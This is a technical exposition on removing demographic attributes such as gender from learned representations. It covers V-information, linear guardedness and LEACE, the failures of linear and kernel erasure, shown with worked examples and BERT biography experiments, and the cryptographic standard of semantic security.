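Decrypting the messages that Xu and colleagues describe also creates V-information. If V is a class of ordinary language-processing programs, an encrypted message has almost no V-information about its topic until it is decrypted.

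Representation learning is similar. BERT's vector for a sentence cannot have more mutual information with the topic than the sentence itself has, but it can make the topic available to a linear classifier. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares this with giving every sentence its own integer. The integers would have as much mutual information with any property of the sentences as BERT's vectors do, but would be far less useful.

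Processing R can make a removed attribute A predictable again. A guarantee against V extends to a processed version of R only if V already contains the rules that first process R and then predict A. Linear classes contain the rules that begin with a linear transformation, so rotating or rescaling R cannot help a linear observer. Taking absolute values can help, because linear classes do not contain rules that begin with that step.

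### Measuring it

Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate V-information by training two models of the same kind. One learns to predict the label from the input, and the other receives an empty input, so it can learn only how common each label is. The estimate is the difference between their average log losses on held-out examples. Its accuracy depends on the amount of data and the complexity of V.

They also define a version for individual examples. The *pointwise V-information* of a person with representation r and attribute a is the observer's log loss when predicting a without r, minus its log loss with r. V-information and mutual information are averages, so they can hide a few exposed people, and pointwise values help with this. When R includes the gender of only a random 1% of people, the pointwise values are about 1 bit for those people and zero for everyone else. A negative value means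 that the observer predicted that person's attribute worse with r than without it.

If the observer also has side information B, such as the diagnosis in the chest X-ray example, the relevant quantity is what R adds to it:

I_V(R→A|B) = H_V(A|B) − H_V(A|B,R).

Hewitt and colleagues estimate this by training one probe on B with zeros in place of R, and another on B and R together. They used it to study where ELMo, an early language model, holds information about parts of speech. The usual method subtracts the score of a probe on simple word vectors, and it gave the model's first and second contextual layers 0.20 and 0.16 bits. When the probes also received the word vectors, the scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline between layers was in information that the word vectors already supplied.

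Optional ignorance can fail when the observer has two inputs, B and R. If a network has a fixed, random first layer that mixes them, the observer cannot ignore R while still using B. Hewitt and colleagues note that a trainable first layer avoids this problem, because the observer can then set the weights on R to zero.

V-information also lets researchers compare observers of the same material on one scale. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) analysed over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They had one language model make decisions about the listings and trained another to predict those decisions with and without the listings' text. Listings created after the release of ChatGPT contained 0.143 bits more machine-usable information about the decisions, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human participants found little or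 no change in the information people could use.

### Guardedness

*Guardedness* turns the measure into a condition that an edit either meets or fails. Ravfogel and colleagues say that an edit ε-guards the representation against V if

I_V(R→A) < ε.

Exact guardedness means the V-information is zero, so the best rule in V has no lower log loss than the best rule that ignores R. For a log-linear class, a researcher can estimate V-information by subtracting the log loss of a fitted logistic regression from the entropy of the attribute.

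*LEACE* generalises the definition by adding a set of loss functions. R guards A against V and a set of losses if, for every loss in the set, no other random vector would give the best rule in V a higher expected loss. If V contains all constant rules, R guards A exactly when no rule in V beats the best constant rule under any of the losses. If log loss is the only loss in the set, the definition reduces to zero V-information.

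*Linear guardedness* is the case in which V contains all linear predictors and the set of losses contains all non-negative convex losses. A loss is convex if the loss of an average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Log loss and squared error are both convex in the linear scores. The definition does not cover accuracy, because counting mistakes gives a non-convex loss that jumps from 0 to 1 as a score crosses a threshold.

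### Why equal averages are enough

The central theorem in *LEACE* is that R linearly guards A exactly when the average of R is the same in every group. Half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average.

Let a linear predictor produce the scores b + WR, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants, and let L be a convex loss. Write m_a for the average of R in the group with A = a. Jensen's inequality applies within each group:

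E[L(b + WR, a) | A = a] ≥ L(b + Wm_a, a).

The right-hand side is the loss that the predictor would have if everyone in the group had the group's average vector. If all the averages equal the same vector m, then combining the groups in proportion to their size gives

E[L(b + WR, A)] ≥ E[L(b + Wm, A)].

Since b + Wm is the same for everyone, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant prediction. Every linear predictor therefore has at least as high a loss as some constant prediction, so R guards A.

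To prove the other direction, take an attribute with values 0 and 1 and a logistic regression that starts with all its weights at zero and gives A = 1 its overall probability p. As the weight on coordinate i of R moves away from zero, the log loss in nats initially changes at a rate of −Cov(R_i, A). If that covariance is positive, a small positive weight lowers the loss, and if it is negative, a small negative weight does. R can guard A only if every covariance is zero. Since

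Cov(R_i, A) = p(1 − p)(E[R_i | A = 1] − E[R_i | A = 0]),

this happens exactly when the two averages are equal. For attributes with more values, the same result holds with a separate 0-or-1 variable for each value.

The second half of the proof used only log loss, so if logistic regression can do no better than the best constant predictor, neither can any linear predictor under any other convex loss. When all the covariances are zero, a linear regression explains none of the variance in A, so the linear-Gaussian V-information is also zero.

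### Average scores and actual decisions

*LEACE* lists another equivalent condition, which it calls "statistical parity". Its appendix defines this as a function having the same average output in every group, and shows that every linear function of R has this property exactly when the average of R is the same in every group. The outputs are scores rather than decisions, so if an employer interviews everyone whose score exceeds a threshold, groups with equal average scores can still be interviewed at different rates.

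The difference can be very large. Suppose R is 0 for every woman, and for men it is 1 with probability 90% and −9 with probability 10%. The average is 0 in both groups, so R satisfies linear guardedness exactly and its log-linear V-information is zero. But the rule "man if R is above 0.5" is right about every woman and 90% of the men, which makes it 95% accurate if the groups are equally large. An employer who used this threshold to choose whom to interview would interview 90% of the men and none of the women. If the mutual information between R and gender were at most 0.01 bits, this gap would be at most about 12 percentage points.

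He and colleagues make a related point about AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen man scores higher than a randomly chosen woman. In this example it is 0.9. A logistic regression trained to predict gender would miss the pattern because any useful weight would add more loss on the few men at −9 than it removed elsewhere. A classifier trained for another task might still place its threshold between the women and the other men if that task's labels happened to follow the same division.

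Ravfogel and colleagues offer a second definition, based on accuracy, that addresses this problem. It requires that R raise the best accuracy achievable by rules in V by less than ε. The example fails badly, since R raises accuracy from 50% to 95%. The paper proves that if the two groups are equally large and the definition holds for binary log-linear rules, every yes/no decision by such a rule comes close to demographic parity. It measures the gap by adding the differences between the groups in their rates of "yes" and "no". This sum is at most 4ε, so the rate of "yes" alone differs by at most 2ε.

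Their own example to motivate this definition is a classifier that always puts slightly more than 50% on the correct value. At 51%, it would always be right, but its log loss would still be 0.97 bits. That case would not count as guarded against a log-linear class with unlimited weights, because larger weights would make the same classifier confident and bring its loss close to zero. The example with men at 1 and −9 is stronger because no choice of weights reduces the log loss at all.

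### The LEACE edit

Consider edits that multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant vector. Such an edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when the matrix turns the covariances between X and A into zeros. Many edits qualify, including the useless one that replaces every vector with zero. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance between each vector and its edited version. Its formula is

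r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average of all the vectors. W now stands for a *whitening* matrix, which rescales and mixes the coordinates so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. P picks out the part of the whitened vector that lies in the directions correlated with A. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector. In effect, LEACE whitens the data, deletes the directions correlated with A, and then undoes the whitening.

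An attribute with two values has only one such direction. If c is the difference between the group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of X (assumed invertible), the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

Every vector moves parallel to the line between the two group averages, and a linear score determines how far.

*LEACE* includes a small example in two dimensions. The first coordinate is −1 or +1 with equal probability and is independent of A. The second equals the first plus 1 if A = 1, and the first minus 1 if A = 0. There are four equally likely vectors:

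| A | Original | Whitened | After deleting one direction | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |
| 0 | (−1, −2) | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |

The original averages are (0, 1) for A = 1 and (0, −1) for A = 0. After the edit, both averages are (0, 0), and every vector has moved a distance of 1, so the average squared change is 1.

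A more obvious edit would set the second coordinate to zero, since only that coordinate differs on average between the groups. This also achieves linear guardedness, but it moves two of the vectors by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE makes a smaller average squared change because the first coordinate helps predict the second. It replaces the second coordinate with the part that can be predicted from the first, which is unrelated to A.

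In this example, the edited vectors have the same distribution in both groups, so even the mutual information is zero. The theorem does not guarantee this in general. LEACE does not change the data with women at 0 and men at −1 or +1, because the two groups' averages already match.

If the editor knows A for every vector, a simpler edit generally changes the data even less. It shifts all vectors in a group by the same amount so that the group's average equals the overall average. The standard formula needs A only for the data used to fit it, so it can also be used on new vectors with no recorded attribute.

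In practice, the averages and covariances come from a sample. After the edit, the group averages match exactly on that sample, but He and colleagues caution that they may not match on new data. A logistic regression fitted to the same edited sample must give every vector the same score, so its chance-level result there follows from the algebra and is not evidence about vectors from people outside the sample.

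### Gender in the BERT vectors

On the BERT vectors for the biographies, LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance by deleting only one direction. *LEACE* compares this with two earlier methods, set to remove between 1 and 100 directions. One was the repeated deletion procedure from *Null It Out*. The other, RLACE, trains a classifier to predict gender and an edit that makes the classifier fail. RLACE came close to chance, but only LEACE reached it with a small change to the vectors, and it ran about a hundred times faster.

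The effect on profession prediction was less complete. Before the edit, the larger the share of women in a profession, the better the classifier recognised its women relative to its men, with a correlation of 0.867. After the edit, the correlation was 0.392. Refitting the classifier on the edited vectors raised its accuracy only slightly, to 78.1%, and widened the gap between women and men again. A gap can remain because the theorem guarantees only that each profession's average score is the same for women and men. The classifier assigns each biography to the profession with the highest score, and the right profession can still score highest more often for one group than for the other.

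## Why a guarantee against one class does not cover a stronger one

A guarantee against a large class of observers also covers every smaller class inside it, if both contain all constant predictions. The reverse is false, and the equal-averages theorem from *LEACE* helps to show why. Suppose every observer in V computes the same list of features from R and runs a logistic regression on them. The theorem, applied to those features instead of the coordinates of R, implies that the V-information is zero exactly when each feature has the same average in every group.

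Log-linear observers use the coordinates as features, so zero V-information against them requires the groups to have the same average for each coordinate. If the observers can also use the squares of the coordinates, the averages of the squares have to match too. A neural network learns its own features, so zero V-information against a class of networks requires equal averages for every feature that any network in the class could compute. For any of these classes, zero V-information doesn't limit how much the groups differ in anything other than the averages of that class's features.

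Two distributions can agree on many averages and still have no values in common. The next three examples show how much a guarantee can miss. In each, two equally common groups have equal averages, so linear guardedness holds exactly and LEACE would leave the data unchanged.

### A product of signs

Let R be two independent coin flips, R₁ and R₂, each equal to +1 or −1, and let A be their product. R is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when A is +1, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when A is −1. Both groups average (0, 0), so the log-linear V-information is zero. But multiplying the two numbers gives A every time, so I(R;A) is 1 bit.

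An observer that can also use products of two coordinates would recover A in this case, but it fails when a third flip is added. If A = R₁R₂R₃, the vectors with A = +1 are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Each coordinate averages zero over these four vectors, and so does each product of two different coordinates. The same is true when A = −1. The two groups therefore have the same averages, variances and correlations, even though R determines A.

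The pattern continues for any number k of flips. Because the square of each flip is 1, every polynomial of degree below k reduces to a weighted sum of products of distinct flips, each omitting at least one flip. When such a product is multiplied by A, the flips they share cancel, leaving the product of the omitted flips, which averages zero. Each product therefore has zero covariance with A, and so does the polynomial. By the *LEACE* theorem, no polynomial of degree below k can beat a constant prediction under log loss or any other convex loss.

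At degree k, the product of all the flips becomes available as a feature, and a large enough weight on it brings the log loss arbitrarily close to zero. The V-information therefore rises from 0 to 1 bit between degree k − 1 and degree k. So for any degree a guarantee covers, some representation satisfies it completely but fully reveals the attribute to observers one degree higher.

An attribute can have a high polynomial degree and still be easy to compute. Multiplying 100 signs takes 99 multiplications, whereas recovering an encrypted attribute without the key may be infeasible.

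### A difference in spread

Real vectors rarely consist of exact signs, but groups often differ in spread. Suppose R is a single number, normally distributed around 0 in both groups, with variance 1 in the narrow group and 9 in the wide one. The two groups are equally likely where |R| is about 1.57. An observer who guesses "wide" beyond that point and "narrow" within it is right about 88% of the narrow group and 60% of the wide one, or 74% overall. The mutual information between R and the group is about 0.27 bits.

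The log-odds (in nats) that a person belongs to the wide group are 0.44R² − 1.10, so a logistic regression given R² as an extra input can make the best possible forecast. Adding that one feature raises the V-information from zero to the full 0.27 bits.

A plain cutoff on R also treats the groups differently. If R is a score and an employer interviews everyone above 1.57, it interviews 30% of the wide group but only 6% of the narrow group.

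### The same rules under a different loss

The employer's cutoff is a linear rule, but linear guardedness does not rule it out because the number of wrong decisions is not a convex loss. The comparison with accuracy is easier in a symmetric version of the earlier example, where men were at 1 or −9. When A = 1, R is +1 with probability 90% and −9 with probability 10%. When A = 0, the signs are reversed.

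Both averages are 0, so the log-linear V-information is zero, but guessing A = 1 whenever R is positive is right 90% of the time. A logistic regression with a weight of 1 makes the same guesses. Its average log loss is 1.71 bits, compared with 1 bit for ignoring R, because each of the rare errors has a loss of about 13 bits. Reducing the weight to 0.1 lowers the average loss to 1.02 bits, and no weight brings it below 1.

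*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) uses the same arrangement on a different scale. It proves that for any convex loss, there are data that some threshold classifies almost perfectly, but on which the linear rule with the lowest loss is wrong almost every time. In the example above, moving the outliers from ±9 to ±10 makes the group averages differ slightly in the misleading direction, so logistic regression fits a negative weight and is wrong 90% of the time.

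This kind of failure requires some scores to be much larger than others. Suppose we measure a linear score from its threshold and scale it so that correct guesses clear the threshold by at least 1 (the margin). Suppose also that no score exceeds B in absolute value, and let ν be the error rate averaged over the two groups. The groups' average scores then differ by at least 2 − 2ν(B + 1), so if the averages are equal, ν must be at least 1/(B + 1). Scores up to 9 times the margin therefore allow 90% accuracy, as in the example, while 99% accuracy requires scores up to 99 times the margin.

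The product of two signs, A = R₁R₂, has the same structure. The linear score R₁ + R₂ − 1 equals A for three of the four vectors, but it is −3 at (−1, −1), where A is +1. Thresholding this score at zero therefore predicts A with 75% accuracy.

With k signs, some polynomial of degree k − 1 equals A at every vector except one, where it is −(2ᵏ − 1) times A. Subtracting from A a function that equals 2ᵏA at that vector and zero elsewhere gives this polynomial, because the degree-k terms cancel. For ten signs, the polynomial has the same sign as A 99.9% of the time, even though the V-information for logistic regressions on polynomials of degree nine is zero.

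| Example | Log-linear V-information | Best accuracy of a linear threshold | Best accuracy of any rule | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two signs | 0 | 75% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Variances of 1 and 9 | 0 | 62% | 74% | 0.27 bits |
| +1 or −9, signs reversed | 0 | 90% | 100% | 1 bit |

All three examples fail the accuracy-based definition from Ravfogel and colleagues, which allows R to raise the best accuracy in V only by less than ε. That definition protects decisions because a yes/no decision by a log-linear rule can also be used to guess A. If the rate of "yes" differs by g between two equally large groups, the guess is right with probability ½ + g/2. An accuracy gain below ε therefore keeps g below 2ε, and adding the equal difference in the rate of "no" gives their limit of 4ε. In the third example, accuracy rises by 0.4, and a threshold at zero gives "yes" for 90%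 of one group and 10% of the other. The two differences add up to 1.6, which is four times the accuracy gain, so the limit cannot be improved.

With equally large groups and zero tolerance, the accuracy-based definition prevents any observer, linear or not, from predicting A from R better than chance. If no linear threshold beats chance, every linear score has the same distribution in both groups, not only the same average. The Cramér-Wold theorem states that the distributions of all linear scores together determine the distribution of the vector, so R must be independent of A.

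This result fails if even a small tolerance is allowed. Let A be the product of 100 signs, and pair up the vectors that differ only in one particular sign. The two vectors in a pair have opposite values of A, so a rule that gives both the same answer is right about exactly one of them. The rule can exceed 50% accuracy only through pairs where its two answers differ. For a linear threshold, the share of such pairs equals the size of the correlation between its answer and the sign that differs. The squares of the 100 correlations add up to at most 1, so at least one correlation has size at most 0.1. Therefore no linear threshold can be more than 55% accurate, although R determines A completely.

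Neither the accuracy-based definition nor the one based on log-linear V-information implies the other. When groups differ in size, the first can hold while the second fails. Suppose 10% of people belong to a minority, and R is "yes" for half of the minority and a tenth of the majority. Among the people marked "yes", the majority still outnumbers the minority by nine to five, so the best guess is always "majority". R therefore adds nothing to accuracy, and the accuracy-based definition holds exactly. But the rate of "yes" differs by 40 percentage points between the groups, and the log-linear V-information is about 0.06 bits.

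### One more processing step

In many applications, the person who might learn A sees only the output of a classifier that uses R. Processing can create V-information, so guarding R does not automatically guard that output. Ravfogel and colleagues studied the case where the classifier is itself log-linear.

Their positive result applies when A and the classifier's prediction Ŷ each have two values. If the V-information from R to A is below ε, so is the V-information from Ŷ to A. In the proof, an observer who sees only Ŷ can guess that A matches Ŷ, guess the opposite, or always give the same answer. Each of these strategies is also a linear threshold rule on R, or a constant, so an observer with R can do at least as well.

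The theorem does not apply to ordinary logistic regression. It requires a *discretised* class, in which a rule can assign only the probabilities δ and 1 − δ, depending on which side of a line the vector falls. If δ is the larger of the two, the average log loss depends only on how often the rule is right, and the V-information equals

(gain in accuracy) × log₂(δ / (1 − δ)).

The discretised version of guardedness is therefore the accuracy-based definition multiplied by a constant. In the example with values of ±1 and ±9, accuracy rises by 0.4. With δ = 0.9, the V-information is 0.4 × 3.17 ≈ 1.27 bits, so the data are far from guarded.

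Without the discretisation, the theorem's conclusion fails on the same example. The ordinary log-linear V-information from R about A is zero, but a binary classifier with its threshold at zero produces a decision Ŷ that agrees with A 90% of the time. Ŷ therefore gives a log-linear observer 0.53 bits about A. So a company that has only checked that logistic regression can't predict gender from its vectors can't cite the theorem to show that its yes/no decisions don't reveal gender.

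With more than two labels, a classifier's predictions can fully reveal an attribute A even after linear erasure. Earlier work had argued that a final linear layer could not recover the erased attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues agree that the layer's scores carry no linear information about A, but point out that choosing the label with the highest score is not a linear operation.

Their example uses data in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with the same value of A in opposite quadrants. In the simplest case, A is the product of the signs of the two coordinates. A softmax classifier with four labels can use the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). At the point (1, 1), the four scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier predicts the first label, and it predicts a different label in each of the other quadrants. A second log-linear model then only has to learn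 which two labels go with A = +1. The label predicted from R therefore has the full bit of information about A, even though R had zero V-information about it.

They extend this to any arrangement in which linear boundaries divide the space into K regions that each contain only one value of A. A K-label softmax classifier can then reveal the attribute to any desired degree. Almost any finite dataset meets the condition with enough labels, because a softmax classifier can assign each vector to the nearest of K chosen points, and one label per distinct vector is enough to identify them all. The smallest sufficient number of labels is what matters in practice.

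The researchers used BERT vectors of the biographies in Bias in Bios and edited them with RLACE. After the edit, log-linear models predicted gender with an accuracy less than 2% above that of always guessing the more common gender. The researchers then trained two log-linear models together. The first assigned each biography one of K labels, and the second predicted gender from the label. They tried K = 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and measured how much the labels revealed about gender on held-out biographies. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all of the information about gender.

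This is strong evidence that the edit left gender information in the vectors that a very simple model can use. It doesn't show that an ordinary profession classifier would reveal as much, because the labels in this test did not stand for professions and were selected during training to reveal gender.

In a separate test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell apart the professions in each of 15 pairs, such as physician and nurse. Its yes/no predictions revealed much less about gender than yes/no labels chosen to reveal it, and those labels revealed less than the unedited vectors did. RLACE protects against ordinary log-linear models, but the theorem concerns discretised ones, so the researchers applied the discretisation after training. The experiment therefore tests the theorem only approximately.

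### When a guarantee does extend

Zero V-information implies zero mutual information if V contains the best possible predictor of A from R. The lowest loss achievable in V is then H(A|R), so V-information equals mutual information. In the spread example, logistic regression on R and R² meets this condition, but logistic regression on R alone does not.

It is hard to know whether V contains the best predictor. If R and A are independent, the best predictor is a constant, which every class considered here contains, so assuming that V contains the best predictor can amount to assuming the conclusion. The argument is useful only if there is a separate reason to believe that the best predictor has a particular form, such as knowledge of how the data arose.

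One such case is two groups in which R follows a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix. The log-odds of belonging to one group are then a linear function of R, so the log-linear class contains the best predictor. More directly, a normal distribution depends only on its mean and covariance, so once the means are equal, the two distributions are the same.

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses vectors by projecting them onto the few directions that preserve the most variation. In *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, Kleindessner et al. (2023) wanted a projection from which no function could predict a person's demographic group. Because one may not exist, they settled for the best projection that gives the groups equal averages. They proved that it meets the original goal if the groups are normal with equal covariances and the sample is infinitely large,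 since normal distributions with the same average and covariance are identical. LEACE has the same property because it applies the same linear map and shift to everyone, which keeps normal groups normal and equal covariances equal.

The condition applies to each group separately, so it isn't enough for the data as a whole to look roughly normal. The spread example meets only half of the condition, because its groups are normal but have unequal variances. Kleindessner and colleagues offer a variant that also tries to equalise the groups' covariances, which would help in that example but not with a product of three signs. The BERT vectors evidently did not meet the condition, since gender could not have been recovered with a handful of labels if the two groups had the same distribution.

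Their paper also describes a method that protects against some linear observers but not others. To trade fairness against accuracy, the method attaches to each fair vector a copy of the ordinary PCA vector, multiplied by a small number λ. A model trained with a penalty on large weights will make little use of the copy, so its predictions are approximately fair. But anyone who divides the copy by λ recovers the original PCA vector, along with all the demographic information in it.

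### Characteristic kernels and HSIC

Another approach is to compare enough features to detect any difference between the groups. A *kernel* is a function k(r, r′) that measures how similar two vectors are. It equals the inner product of two lists of features, φ(r) and φ(r′), which can be infinitely long. With the linear kernel, r · r′, the features are the vector's coordinates.

A kernel is *characteristic* if any two variables with the same average features have the same distribution. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) states this definition formally. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖r − r′‖²/σ²), is characteristic, but the linear kernel is not, because many different distributions share an average. Polynomial kernels are not characteristic either, because their features stop at a fixed degree and cannot represent a product of more signs than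 that degree.

The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), introduced by Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005), turns this idea into a number. It uses one kernel for R and another for A, and sums the squared covariances between every feature of R and every feature of A. With linear kernels, this is the sum of the squared entries of the ordinary covariance matrix, and it detects only linear relationships (*Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes*, 2014). With characteristic kernels, HSIC is zero only if R and A are independent, so zero implies I(R;A) = 0.

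For an attribute coded as 0 or 1, with a linear kernel for A, the formula becomes

HSIC = p²(1 − p)² × (E[k(R₁, R₁′)] + E[k(R₀, R₀′)] − 2E[k(R₁, R₀)]),

where p is the share of people with A = 1. R₁ and R₁′ are the vectors of two people drawn independently from that group, and R₀ and R₀′ come from the other group. The expression in the large brackets is the squared distance between the groups' average features. It is positive if people resemble members of their own group more than members of the other group, on average. In the spread example, the kernel exp(−(r − r′)²/2) gives 0.577 + 0.229 − 2 × 0.302 ≈ 0.20, so HSIC is about 0.013. With a linear kernel for R it would be zero.

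A linear kernel for A can miss dependence when A has more than two values, as age does. With only two values, the average of A determines its distribution, so this problem does not arise. Gretton (2015), in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test*, gives the example of points spread evenly around a circle centered at zero. If R is the horizontal position and A the vertical one, R narrows A down to two equally likely values, equal in size and opposite in sign. The average of A is then zero whatever R is, so HSIC with a linear kernel for A is zero even if the kernel for R is characteristic.

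A small HSIC also guarantees much less than an HSIC of zero. In the earlier example of the product of k signs, with the kernel exp(−‖r − r′‖²/2) for R, the squared distance between the groups' average features is 4 × 0.432ᵏ. For 20 signs this is about 0.0000002, even though R determines A. Simai and colleagues, who penalise HSIC in their erasure method, note that HSIC, unlike mutual information, depends on the choice of kernel and its width. Their theorem that A is unrecoverable assumes exact independence, and they do not claim that training on a finite sample achieves it.

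Some methods use kernels in a weaker way, by mapping vectors to the kernel's features and then doing linear erasure there. In the spread example, suppose the features are R and R². Their averages are 0 and 1 in the narrow group and 0 and 9 in the wide group, so only the average of R² differs. LEACE replaces R² with its overall average, 5, and leaves R alone. No linear observer can now predict the group, but an observer who squares R can still recover all 0.27 bits.

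Akbari and colleagues explain that linear erasure in a kernel's feature space protects against linear observers in that space, but not against observers who process the edited features further. Driving HSIC to zero instead means applying the kernel after the edit, to the vector that observers will receive, and requiring the average features to match there. They note that linear erasure would be enough if the features were approximately Gaussian.

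Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tested whether linear erasure with a single kernel would stop all non-linear classifiers from predicting gender from word vectors. An edited list of features may not correspond to any actual word vector, so they trained a network to produce vectors whose features were close to the edited ones. With polynomial kernels, a classifier that used the same kernel as the edit then predicted gender with an average accuracy of only 59%. A classifier that used a polynomial kernel with different settings reached 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel they used for the edit. Changing a kernel's settings changes its features, so an edit that equalises the averages of one set of features can leave large differences in another.

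## Removal from every efficient observer: the cryptographic standard

The kernel edits stopped observers who used one formula but failed against observers who used another. Cryptographers avoid this problem by letting the observer use any method but limiting how much computation it can do.

### Perfect secrecy needs a long key

Shannon (1949), in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, defined *perfect secrecy*. An encryption system has it if an enemy who intercepts the encrypted message, or ciphertext, assigns each possible message the same probability as before the interception. With the message as A and the ciphertext as R, this condition is I(R;A) = 0. Shannon gave the enemy unlimited time. He also assumed that the enemy knows the method and lacks only the key, because methods tend to become known. Assuming a known method also suits erasure, since anybody can look up the formula for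 an edit such as LEACE.

If the only possible messages are "yes" and "no", two equally likely keys are enough, as in the earlier example R = A XOR K, where K was the key.

Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages. It means that any given ciphertext could have come from any message. If two messages produced the same ciphertext under the same key, the recipient could not tell which was sent, so each message needs a different key to produce that ciphertext. Hiding one balanced bit for each of the 397,340 people in Bias in Bios would require a key of 397,340 random bits, or about 50 kilobytes.

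Reusing a key bit breaks the guarantee. If two people share a bit, each person's R is still independent of that person's A, but comparing the two values of R reveals whether their attributes match. If everyone shares the same bit, learning one person's gender reveals everyone else's.

Erasure needs a key only when someone must later recover A, such as an auditor who has to compare outcomes for women and men.

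### Efficient observers and negligible advantage

Shannon also noted that two ciphers can each have a unique solution but require very different amounts of work to solve. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) defines security in terms of this work. Its definition, *semantic security*, requires that an efficient observer can compute nothing about a message from its ciphertext that the observer could not have computed without the ciphertext. This requirement covers every property of the message and every probability distribution over messages.

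An observer is efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, which is defined relative to a *security parameter*, k, that sets the size of the key. The number of steps must be at most a constant times some fixed power of k, such as k³. Doubling k from 100 to 200 multiplies k³ by 8, but it raises the number of steps needed to try every k-bit key, 2ᵏ, from about 10³⁰ to about 10⁶⁰. A quantity is *negligible* if, for every power c, it eventually stays below 1/kᶜ as k grows. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible but 1/k¹⁰ is not.

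For an attribute with two values, let D be a program that reads R and outputs 0 or 1. Its *advantage* is

|P(D(R) = 1 | A = 1) − P(D(R) = 1 | A = 0)|.

R meets the cryptographic standard if every polynomial-time D has negligible advantage. If D could be any rule, the largest possible advantage would be the total variation distance d between the groups, so this standard replaces d with a version restricted to efficient rules.

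The advantage of a yes/no decision is also its parity gap, so every decision that an efficient program makes from R alone satisfies demographic parity, apart from a negligible gap. An efficient lender without the key still loses accuracy. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, its error rates for the two groups in the loan example add up to at least 0.4, minus a negligible amount.

Goldwasser and Micali measure an observer by the size of the circuit that carries out its computation. A neural network with fixed weights can be written as such a circuit, so the guarantee covers every network of polynomial size, no matter how long it was trained before the key was chosen.

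### Hiding one attribute under a short key

Their encryption scheme hides one bit at a time, so it can hide a binary attribute. The key holder picks two large secret primes and publishes their product n. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by n.

With the primes 7 and 11, n is 77. The encryptor chooses a random number x that shares no factor with 77 and releases the remainder when x² (for A = 0) or −x² (for A = 1) is divided by 77. If x is 10, then x² is 100, so the ciphertext is 23 for A = 0 and 54 for A = 1.

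Anyone who knows the factor 7 can decrypt these numbers. Dividing a square by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4, unless the square is a multiple of 7. The number 23 leaves a remainder of 2, so A is 0, and 54 leaves a remainder of 5, so A is 1. For larger primes, the key holder uses a test that takes about k³ steps, where k is the length of each prime in bits.

For n = 77, each value of A has 15 possible ciphertexts, and no ciphertext is shared by both values. R therefore determines A, and I(R;A) equals the entropy of A. This holds however large the primes are. An observer with unlimited time can factor n and read the attribute with certainty.

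Nobody knows an efficient way to do this when n has hundreds of digits. One quick test, the Jacobi symbol, identifies some non-squares without the factors, but it has the same value for both kinds of ciphertext here. Goldwasser and Micali assume that telling the two kinds apart, a problem Gauss discussed in 1801, is infeasible. Under that assumption, no efficient observer does noticeably better than guessing A.

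The random choice of x is essential because if each value of A always produced the same ciphertext, anyone could use the public n to encrypt both values and see which result matched. It also lets one short key protect any number of people, since each person's label is encrypted with a new x.

The scheme protects only the label. If R also contains an ordinary BERT vector, an observer can ignore the encrypted number and predict gender from the vector. The standard requires all of R to look the same for women and men to every efficient observer.

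### Why a 51% probe would break the scheme

The proof of security is a *reduction*, which shows how to turn any successful observer into an efficient solution to the problem assumed to be hard. Suppose a program could correctly identify the attribute value of a random ciphertext 51% of the time. To decrypt one particular ciphertext, an attacker could multiply it separately by many random squares. Each product is a random ciphertext of the same attribute value, so the attacker can run the program on each one to get repeated guesses at that value.

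An accuracy of 51% means the program answers "square" two percentage points more often when A = 0 than when A = 1. The attacker can measure both rates in advance, because anyone can encrypt known values. After about 40,000 products, the attacker could identify A from the share of "square" answers with less than one error in 10,000. So if the underlying problem is hard, no efficient program can reach even 51% once k is large enough.

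The definition requires the observer's advantage to be negligible for the same reason. An observer who can repeat an attack polynomially many times can turn an advantage of 1/k¹⁰ into near certainty.

### Later processing cannot undo the guarantee

If R meets the cryptographic standard, then so does T(R) for any efficient processing step T. If an efficient observer could predict A from T(R), then running T followed by that observer would predict A efficiently from R, which the standard rules out. This is a version of the data processing inequality for efficient observers.

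The argument works because polynomial-time computation is *closed under composition*. If T takes k² steps and produces an output of length k², an observer whose number of steps is the cube of its input length takes k⁶ more, so the total is still polynomial in k. Linear classifiers lack this property, which is why taking absolute values or choosing the highest softmax score could make an erased attribute predictable again. Networks with a fixed number of layers and units also lack it, because adding a layer can produce a network outside the class.

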